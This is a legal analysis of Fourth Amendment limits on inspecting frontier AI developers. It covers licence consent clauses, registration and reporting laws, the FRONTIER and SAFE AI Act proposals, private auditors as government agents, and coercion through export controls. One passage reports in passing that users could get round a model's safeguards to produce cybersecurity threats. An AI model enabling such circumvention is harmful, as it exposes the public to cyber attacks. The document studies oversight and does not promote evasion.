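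Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a framework on 1 October for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to have a federal charter, according to Broadband Breakfast. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal safety inspectors could order a company to use its emergency shutdown.

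Jayapal modelled the system on the chartering of national banks, which suggests a different argument for inspection. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court reasoned that a corporation owes its existence to the state, which keeps a right to investigate whether the corporation has exceeded its powers. A federal charter could give the federal government a similar right to investigate AI companies. However, *Hale* also held that corporations have Fourth Amendment rights, and struck down a subpoena for a company's papers as far too broad. Frontier developers are also already incorporated under state law, so they wouldn't owe their existence to a federal charter.

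Consent would be a particularly weak basis for inspection under Jayapal's charter. Nobody could run an AI company without one, so a company could reject the terms only by closing or leaving the country. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic software might not know it needed a charter, in which case it could hardly have agreed to inspections. The conditions also go well beyond safety, requiring companies to recognise unions, seat labour and public-interest representatives on their boards, and pay for the copyrighted works they use. The government could readily justify a visit to check a shutdown mechanism by the danger of the model, but it would need a separate justification for inspecting offices to check on union bargaining.

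### A licence clause allowing entry at any time

Suppose Congress requires a licence to train models above a high threshold of computing power, and every licence includes the sentence "The licensee consents to entry by Commerce Department inspectors at any time." The law makes refusing entry a crime and has no other rules about inspections. A developer signs because it can't train its next model otherwise. At 2 a.m. one Sunday, inspectors arrive at its research office and ask to see everything.

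The clause doesn't specify which places or records it covers. The government would argue that "entry" means the whole building. Citing *Jimeno* and *Merck*, the developer could answer that a reasonable person would read a clause in a safety licence as covering only safety records, and that a right to enter does not include a right to search the computers. The clause also would not cover a cloud company's data centre or an employee's own phone. In *Biswell*, the dealer knew from the annual compilation what inspectors could look at, but this developer has no such guide.

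The government could easily show that some inspections are connected to the licence. A licensing agency worried about stolen weights has an obvious reason to look at how a developer stores them, and if it sets limits on training, it has a reason to read the logs of large runs. Connecting the licence to a search for tax fraud or an examination of the company's advertising business would be much harder. Since the clause mentions no purpose, inspectors could try to use it for all of these. A court might uphold the clause by reading it to cover only licensing matters, but the government shouldn't count on that.

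Proportion is a bigger problem, because "at any time" would allow a visit every night. The inspections that the Court upheld in *Biswell* took place during business hours, and Congress has since limited routine warrantless inspections of gun dealers to one in any 12 months. Two daytime visits a year to a frontier developer would almost certainly be proportionate to the risk. A permanent presence is harder to judge. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where federal rules require operators to provide office space for resident inspectors, but a reactor can contaminate a region, and Congress would need strong evidence that frontier models pose comparable dangers. The developer might point out that the organisers in *Cedar Point* had access for only 360 hours a year, while a full-time evaluator would be there for about 2,000. That difference matters only if the inspection fails the connection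 or proportion test, because the Court's exception for permits applies if it passes both.

If the developer refuses to open the door, the inspectors should not force it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), agents broke into the storeroom of a caterer that held a state liquor licence and a federal tax stamp, neither of which gave them a right to use force. Prosecuting the developer would also be risky. *Birchfield* counts against criminal penalties for refusing a search that people supposedly accepted in advance, and *Camara* and *Patel* protect an owner who wants a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. Suspending the developer's licence is closer to taking away a driver's licence and would be less legally risky.

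A developer should have a chance to argue its case before its licence is suspended for refusing an inspection. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not suspend a driver's licence without a fair procedure, because someone's livelihood might depend on it. Stopping a training run for a week could cost a developer millions of dollars, so an immediate suspension might put as much pressure on it as a fine. An emergency, such as a theft of the weights in progress, could justify suspending the licence first and holding the hearing soon afterwards. If the inspection condition is unlawful, *Koontz* suggests that withholding a licence from a developer that rejects the condition would be unlawful too.

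The developer might instead let the inspectors in, then change its mind when they start copying its researchers' messages. Under the ordinary rules of consent, it could tell them to stop, and the clause would be useless when the agency most needed it. The government would argue that the consent is irrevocable while the developer holds the licence. *Zap* gives some support for holding a company to its agreement, but Zap's staff cooperated throughout, so the Court didn't have to decide whether he could have withdrawn consent. The better view is that the developer could withdraw its consent to the search but would then be in breach of its licence and face whatever consequences the law validly attaches. If it gave up the licence, it would have to stop training but would still have the model. To inspect after that, the agency would need a warrant or a power that didn't depend on the licence.

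Companies already training frontier models when the law takes effect would have the strongest objections. They have built data centres and signed up customers without agreeing to inspections, and the government would be asking them to give up a right in order to continue a lawful business. A start-up that enters the industry later would at least know the terms in advance, as Biswell did. Congress could reduce the problem by applying the clause only to new training runs and giving companies time to prepare. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI progress. A delay would make the choice fairer, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on its computers would still be under heavy pressure to sign, and a court would be aware of that pressure when deciding whether the company signed voluntarily.

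## Does registering, reporting or joining a voluntary testing scheme count as consent?

Registering with an agency, filing reports or joining a voluntary testing scheme is not consent to an on-site inspection. Inspectors may enter under a registration statute only if it also authorises inspections, as US drug law does, and under a contract only as far as its terms allow. A public pledge, such as the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, gives officials no right to enter.

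Neither the current AI disclosure laws nor the published texts of the voluntary schemes appear to give officials access to a developer's premises, though the government has kept some of the schemes' terms secret.

### Why a duty to report is not a duty to admit inspectors

The government can demand a company's records much more easily than it can enter the company's building. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to find out whether they were obeying the federal law on wages and hours. The publishers called this an unreasonable search. The Supreme Court replied that nobody had tried to enter their premises against their will, and that the publishers could object in court before handing anything over. The department could demand the records without evidence of a violation, as long as Congress had authorised the inquiry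 and the demand was relevant and not too broad or vague.

The Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order about their prices. The Court held that an agency may require such reports simply to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. Under these decisions, a developer would struggle to resist a reporting law by arguing that nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

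The test is lenient partly because the officials stay out of non-public areas. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), a Labor Department official walked into a motel and restaurant in Steele, North Dakota, and served a subpoena telling the business to bring its payroll records to a government office. The trial judge refused to enforce it because *Barlow's* required a warrant for inspections. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the official had entered only an area open to the public and the subpoena did not authorise anyone to enter or inspect the rest of the building. The case therefore does not help an inspector who asks to enter non-public areas.

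If the Commerce Department, with authority from Congress, orders a developer to report every large training run, the developer must probably comply. The report does not give an inspector the right to enter the data centre to compare it with the chips' logs. However, a discrepancy between two reports could help the department get a warrant.

### A record-keeping law with inspections attached

Lawmakers sometimes add an inspection clause to a record-keeping duty, and courts examine the clause separately. In *Patel*, the hotel owners challenged only the duty to show their guest registers to the police on demand, not the duty to keep them.

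A federal example is *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016), a Third Circuit ruling on producers of sexually explicit films. The producers must check that their performers are adults and keep records to prove it. Justice Department rules let investigators enter the places where producers kept these records, without notice and normally no more than once every four months, and refusing an inspection was a crime. The court held that the inspection provisions violated the Fourth Amendment. It sent the record-keeping duty back to the trial court for separate review under the First Amendment.

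The government had strong reasons for the law, since the records help keep children out of pornography. The inspections were also narrower than those in most AI proposals, because they covered only one set of records. Even so, the producers' duty to keep those records did not entitle investigators to walk in and read them. A law that required AI developers to keep safety logs and let officials inspect them on demand would face the same objection unless it provided for a warrant or some other review.

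### Drug factories

Registration can lead to inspection if Congress provides for it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires drug manufacturers to register their factories every year with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it makes those factories subject to inspection. Inspectors must show their credentials, give written notice and come at a reasonable time, and refusing to admit them is a crime. At factories that make prescription drugs, they may examine equipment, records, processes and controls, but not financial data or most data on sales, prices, staff and research.

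An older version of the law told inspectors to ask the owner's permission but also made it a crime to refuse. A court convicted the president of an apple-processing company in Washington state for turning inspectors away. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the law did not give owners fair warning of whether they could refuse. Congress removed the reference to permission the next year. Drafters of an AI bill could make the same mistake by describing visits as cooperative in one section and punishing refusal in another.

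The drug law does not rely on consent. It covers every factory that has to register, so a manufacturer cannot avoid inspection by failing to register. Appeals courts have upheld these inspections, following *Biswell*. Congress could use the same wording for AI developers, but the AI industry lacks the drug industry's history of close supervision.

### Data handed over for a registration

A company that submits data to obtain a registration may lose some control over the data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could publish the company's pesticide test data and use them to judge competitors' applications. It argued that the government was taking its trade secrets and owed it compensation.

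The Supreme Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep designated trade secrets confidential, so Monsanto might be entitled to compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. From 1978, the law set out how the agency could use and disclose applicants' data. A company that knew those terms and submitted its data anyway, in return for the right to sell its pesticide, could not claim a taking as long as the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government purpose.

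The government could use *Monsanto* to defend an AI law that let agencies share developers' reports. But in that case the company had already given the EPA the data, and nobody was asking to visit its laboratories. A different part of the pesticide law authorises officials to enter places where companies hold pesticides for sale and lets them obtain warrants. Reading *Monsanto* as a case about consent to searches would make that part of the law unnecessary.

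### The state disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The assessments cover a developer's internal use of its models, which outsiders would otherwise know little about, but the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires only a summary of them.

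Incident reports are due within 15 days, or sooner if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, although they are exempt from public-records requests. Developers know this when they file, so under *Monsanto* they would have little basis for claiming compensation if California shared a report with CAISI, but filing one does not mean they have agreed to let CAISI's staff visit.

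New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But New York will have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and receive their incident reports.

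The choice of department could matter because it supervises banks and insurers, and its examiners are used to working inside the companies they regulate. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives it broad power to write and enforce rules. The department might one day try to use that power to allow site visits to AI developers. But its powers to examine banks come from banking law and do not cover a company merely because it sends the department safety reports. A developer could argue that the legislature had authorised rules about disclosure, not entry.

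Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's survey. An auditor may well need to visit the developer, but would do so under a contract with the company. The duty to hire an auditor does not let state officials come along. The auditor could not let them in either, because someone with permission to work in a building, like the hotel clerk in *Stoner*, does not normally have authority to admit the police.

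### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create a federal register. Section 4(k) would prohibit a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The duty would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

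The disclosure statement would contain the company's names, the addresses of its headquarters and other US offices, its major owners and three contact people. The company would have to renew the statement every year, and would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day it operated without one. This would be a registration requirement rather than a licence. The company could not operate without filing, but section 4(k) would not let the Commerce Department refuse a properly completed statement.

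The July text gives officials no right of entry. A developer that filed its office addresses would show the department where to send letters and perhaps which premises to seek a warrant for, if another statute authorised inspections. The list would not include the data centres it uses unless one counted as an office. Officials could demand documents, namely the reports of the private auditors whom the bill requires developers to hire and, for the largest companies, the supporting materials. Since the bill specifies who must give access to what, a court would be unlikely to read an unwritten power of entry into the registration section.

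Congress could turn the register into an inspection scheme by adding one subsection, as it did for drug factories. It would have to decide whether inspectors could visit only the listed offices or also the places where training happens. The bill's sponsors may have had good reason to leave inspections out, since a register alone is much easier to defend in court.

### What developers promise when they join a testing scheme

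Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) limits this to "covered frontier models", which officials identify by their cyber capabilities. Developers could also help choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order covers access to models, subject to confidentiality and security protections, and doesn't mention offices, data centres or interviews with staff. A developer that takes part consents to testing of the model for the agreed period. Officials who used their remote access to search the company's training records would exceed that consent.

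The full terms are harder to establish because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). An unpublished agreement could provide for visits, and a developer could validly agree to them, but nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether any developer has done so.

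CAISI's agreements with developers also concern models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. It also warns that companies joining the June framework may face more probing questions about how they designed, trained and tested their models, which they can answer without letting anyone into their buildings.

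A related memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June is more likely to bring officials on site. It directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres, which the Congressional Research Service thinks could include joint testing and technical support. If a developer invited government engineers into a data centre to look for security weaknesses, they would be there by consent. They could not open locked cabinets unrelated to that work, but they would not have to ignore evidence of a crime in plain view. A developer would be wise to define the scope of the visit in writing beforehand.

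As with a licence, a developer that withdrew its consent might lose a promised benefit or owe damages for breach of contract, but officials would still have no authority to force their way in.

### The White House accord

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the accord does not list the systems, records or rooms that the auditor may see.

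Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it carries no legal weight. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord suggests that Congress or regulators might eventually turn its steps into law.

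Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the resulting dates. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

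An agreed deadline makes the pledge more definite but does not change who may enter. The companies promised to hire their own auditors, so at most they have consented to entry by those auditors. The White House can publicly criticise a company that misses the deadline, and the Federal Trade Commission might demand documents from one that falsely tells customers an auditor has checked its controls.

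A company does not give up its privacy by publicly promising to allow outside scrutiny, just as it keeps its Fourth Amendment rights against the tax authorities when it opens its books to its accountant. Courts would also be reluctant to treat safety promises as a waiver of constitutional rights, because that would discourage companies from making them.

### Consent under the threat of export controls

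On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) gives the timeline. Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks. Within days of Fable's public release, the department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using it and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The department cited reports that users could get round the model's safeguards and generate cybersecurity threats. Anthropic could not tell which users were US citizens, so it switched the models off worldwide. On 26 June the department let a limited group of vetted users have Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

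The episode showed every developer what the government could do to a company whose model worried officials, although it did not involve a demand to enter Anthropic's offices. If an official now asks a developer to allow a voluntary visit, the developer may reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused.

The administration maintains that the scheme is voluntary. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the government as partnering with innovators rather than stifling them. The government can also argue that the June controls responded to a specific security problem and ended once the department was satisfied. Export controls are a legitimate power, and a company doesn't act under duress just because it knows its regulator has powers.

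Critics on the left and right dispute that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind such requests, although it accepts that the government may have had legitimate reasons for that action. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the system "a licensing system in disguise". He considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing because it has no public standards and no clear route of appeal, and he concludes that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation.

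Anthropic had cooperated, and the department still restricted its models in June. This suggests that joining the scheme offers little protection, but it doesn't show that the government punishes companies for staying out. Other developers still have reason to be nervous, and OpenAI's response shows how much influence an informal request can have.

A court deciding whether a developer consented to a visit would look at all the circumstances, including any threat. The Supreme Court took the test for voluntary consent largely from cases about confessions. In *Lynumn v. Illinois* (1963), police told a woman that she could lose her children and their state aid if she did not cooperate, and the Court held that her confession was not voluntary. A company with a large legal team is much less vulnerable than she was, but a threat to shut down its main product in 90 minutes could put severe pressure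 on any company.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) may be a better guide to what counts as a threat from a regulator. The gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to cut ties with it, hinting at leniency over other violations if they did. The Supreme Court let the First Amendment lawsuit proceed after considering the official's power over the companies, the words used and how the insurers reacted. A court could consider the same factors for a "voluntary" inspection. The official's power would count in the developer's favour, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls.

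Suppose CAISI asks to see how a developer stores the weights of a model it is about to release, and the developer's lawyer asks what will happen if the company refuses. If the official says nothing will happen and the company agrees, its consent is probably valid, even if its directors are thinking of June. If the official says the department would have to reconsider whether foreigners may use the model, the developer has a strong argument that its consent was coerced.

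The government might reply that it was only describing a lawful option. Courts often accept consent given after police truthfully said they would apply for a warrant. The government's reply would be stronger if officials already had evidence that the model was dangerous to export and the visit would help resolve the concern. It would fail if they used the threat to get into parts of the company that had nothing to do with exports.

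Few developers may want to test in court whether their consent was real, and without a lawsuit no judge would decide the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims.

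The FRONTIER Act's July text could reduce the pressure. Under it, the executive branch could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order under the act, with written reasons and a right to a hearing. A developer could sue if officials used another power for that purpose. But the Commerce Department could still restrict a model on ordinary export-control grounds, so a developer that turned inspectors away might fear losing its foreign customers.

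## Does it matter whether the inspector is a government official or a private auditor?

The legal difference is limited, because a private auditor who acts as the government's agent must also obey the Fourth Amendment. If federal law forced a developer to hire an auditor and let it in, a court would probably treat the auditor as acting for the government, so Congress would still have to justify the entry. The choice between officials and private auditors would also affect who pays the inspectors, how independent they are and what powers they can hold.

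### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act has two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and then a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would station government evaluators inside companies. It would also let CAISI require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, they report.

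The best argument for stationing an evaluator inside an AI developer is that reading the training logs and talking to the engineers every day gives them a much better chance of finding out whether people or AI agents did the research behind a model. Testing the finished model reveals little about this.

In its announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised strong government oversight with due process, civil penalties and emergency powers, but did not mention the evaluators. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text. It is therefore unclear what would happen if a company refused to admit an evaluator, or which rooms and records the evaluator could see.

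If the developer withdrew its consent, it would be hard to keep the evaluator in place, because neither a warrant nor the exception for closely regulated industries suits a permanent posting.

### Licensed auditors under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would apply to companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate, including for models used only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.

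Under the bill as received in the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer must give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to any other information the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but only if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes access "at any time", which sounds broader, but a court would follow the bill's text.

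Section 5 does not mention entering a building. The bill's separate requirement for a yearly compliance audit does mention premises, but only to let the developer protect sensitive material by insisting that the auditor read it on site and take no copies. An IVO could do much of its work remotely. When it cannot check something any other way, it would have a good argument that "access" to systems includes visiting a data centre, but a developer could answer that Congress would have mentioned entry if it had wanted to allow it.

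The Commerce Department would have considerable control over the process. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials from the developer or the IVO.

A developer that refused the IVO access would face a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation, so a 60-day dispute could cost $60 million. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted into the scheme, would have to sue to collect, so a judge would hear the developer's objections before it had to pay. But section 5 does not pause the daily penalties while the parties argue. The developer could argue that this risk denies it the real chance to object protected by *Patel*.

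The penalty list also appears to contain a drafting error. It omits the duty to give officials the unredacted material but includes a subsection that only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction to enforce any part of section 5. An injunction would be the safer remedy anyway, because a judge would decide whether the demand was lawful before the developer had to comply.

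Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November. It would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and add that Obernolte is not formally on it. The access rules may change, but the July wording remains the best guide to them.

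### Anthropic's draft bill

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each covered developer and its models, and report any imminent risk of the most serious kinds within 72 hours. Only the department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

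Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Registration gives the government less say than licensing does over who may act as an evaluator. If the department could neither choose the evaluators nor direct their work, a developer would find it harder to argue that they were government agents. But the law would still compel the developer to accept an evaluation, and the evaluators would still have to report to the government in some cases.

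### When a private search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict searches by private parties acting without government involvement, under *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). After a company dismissed an executive, its representatives broke into his private safe and desk, and the company later gave some of his papers to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let prosecutors keep them because no official had taken part in the search. Similarly, an engineer who copied a developer's safety logs without any official's encouragement and sent them to the Commerce Department would not violate the Fourth Amendment, though the engineer might break other laws.

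*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) addressed what officials may do after a private search. FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that an agent could look at what the employees had already found, since the owner no longer had any privacy in it. Officials who go further than the private search need a separate legal basis.

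The extent of a private search can be hard to determine when the evidence is digital. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four email attachments as child abuse images, and an officer opened them without a warrant although no Google employee had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer had gone beyond Google's search. Other appeals courts have allowed similar searches. If an auditor used AI tools to flag suspicious entries among millions of log lines, it is uncertain whether an official could read those entries without a warrant.

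*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) is the most important case for AI auditors. Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after major accidents, and allowed them to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. The Supreme Court readily found that the Fourth Amendment applied to the required tests, because a railway that carries them out acts under government compulsion.

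The Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the optional tests too, because the government had done more than passively accept a private search. It had overridden conflicting state laws and union agreements, made clear that it wanted the tests, and given itself a right to receive the results. Employees who refused a test had to leave safety-related work.

### Is an IVO the government's agent?

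An IVO under the July FRONTIER bill resembles the railways carrying out required tests. The law would force the developer to hire and admit the IVO, which would send its findings to the government. This would be an even more direct use of government power, because the developer would have to submit to a search itself, while the railways searched their workers on the government's orders. The argument would be strongest when the Commerce Department ordered an extra assessment, because officials would have chosen the time and purpose of the search.

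A private body with public duties can also count as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that receives reports of child abuse images from internet companies, had opened a suspect's email. The Tenth Circuit held that the centre was a governmental entity, or at least a government agent, partly because federal law gave it special powers and duties. An IVO would also have special duties, but unlike the centre, it would not depend on government money.

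The government's best reply is that US law already forces companies to open their records to private examiners. Public companies must hire outside accountants, and courts do not normally treat an accountant's request for a ledger as a government search. Stockbrokers must generally join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its members, demands their records and disciplines them. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), brokers objected to interview demands from FINRA's predecessor while prosecutors ran a related investigation. The Second Circuit held that the demands were the organisation's own and not the government's.

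That case was decided on evidence that the organisation had acted independently. An IVO could be just as independent during a routine review if it chose its own questions and methods. It could no longer claim independence if Commerce Department staff began to suggest which researchers to interview. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced a fraud investigation to Deutsche Bank's lawyers, who interviewed a trader under threat of dismissal. The trader's statements to the lawyers therefore counted as compelled by the government.

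A court would probably treat the IVO's compulsory access as government action, though the FINRA cases make this less certain than it would be under *Skinner* alone. If it did, the IVO would need one of the usual grounds for entry. The developer's contract with the IVO would be weak evidence of consent, for the same reason that a compulsory licence is.

*Skinner* might offer another justification. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests without warrants because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement, followed standard rules, and had to take place before alcohol left the blood. The government could argue that evidence at an AI developer might also disappear, because staff can delete logs. But an IVO may refer any violation of section 5 to the Attorney General. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a similar justification where a public hospital tested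 pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. *Ferguson* is an imperfect comparison, because FRONTIER's referrals would mostly lead to civil penalties.

A statute that relies on private inspectors should also explicitly authorize them to enter. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency sent private contractors with its officials to inspect Stauffer Chemical plants, and the company refused to admit the contractors. The Clean Air Act allowed entry by the agency's "authorized representatives". Two appeals courts held that this phrase did not cover contractors, and another held that it did. The Supreme Court ruled for Stauffer in 1984, but only because the government had already lost the same argument against the same company. The SAFE AI Act could raise this problem if CAISI filled its evaluator posts with contractors.

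### The voluntary auditors of 2026

The auditors that developers are hiring now are in a safer legal position. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, relevant training data and researchers. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

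OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Under *Skinner*, government encouragement can turn a private search into a government one. A court would probably still regard the auditors as private, because the developers chose them and agreed the terms, and the accord imposes no legal penalty on a company that refuses. That could change if officials threatened a reluctant company or arranged to receive everything the auditors found.

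### How much power can a private body have?

FINRA has also faced the objection that Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency supervises it. FINRA had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for allegedly violating an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, had reviewed the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to win on this objection and barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had passed. The court allowed FINRA to hold its hearing, though one judge would have stopped the whole proceeding.

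In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run the federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept the final say.

FRONTIER's IVOs would likely satisfy this rule because they could investigate, recommend and refer, but only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model and only a court could order a penalty. Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to halt a model to a judge, so its evaluators would face even less legal risk. An AI body modelled on FINRA would face more risk if it could bar a developer from training models. To survive a challenge like Alpine's, it would need the Commerce Department to review any such ban before it took effect.

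To answer the objection about delegated power, a private body would stress how closely the government supervises it. A developer could then use that argument to show that the body's inspectors were government agents.

### Independence and expertise

Government evaluators would not depend on fees from the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier labs, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Representative Gottheimer said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

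An IVO would have a financial interest in keeping its client. FRONTIER tries to limit this by requiring conflict-of-interest rules and letting the Under Secretary revoke a licence. The AI Evaluator Forum would go further and bar embedded evaluators from any other significant business with frontier developers. It also wants each company to admit several organisations, so that evaluators can publish their disagreements. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that industry may capture its overseers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

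Private auditors have some distance from the administration, which developers care about. In 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on the company's models in June. A developer in a dispute with the White House might reasonably prefer a private auditor, although under FRONTIER the department could still demand the auditor's files.

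### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Two US industries already have government staff on site for long periods. One is nuclear power, where inspectors' access is a condition of the operator's licence. Under section 50.70 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an operator must let inspectors examine the records, premises and activities related to its licence. Resident inspectors receive "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety rules. Plant employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

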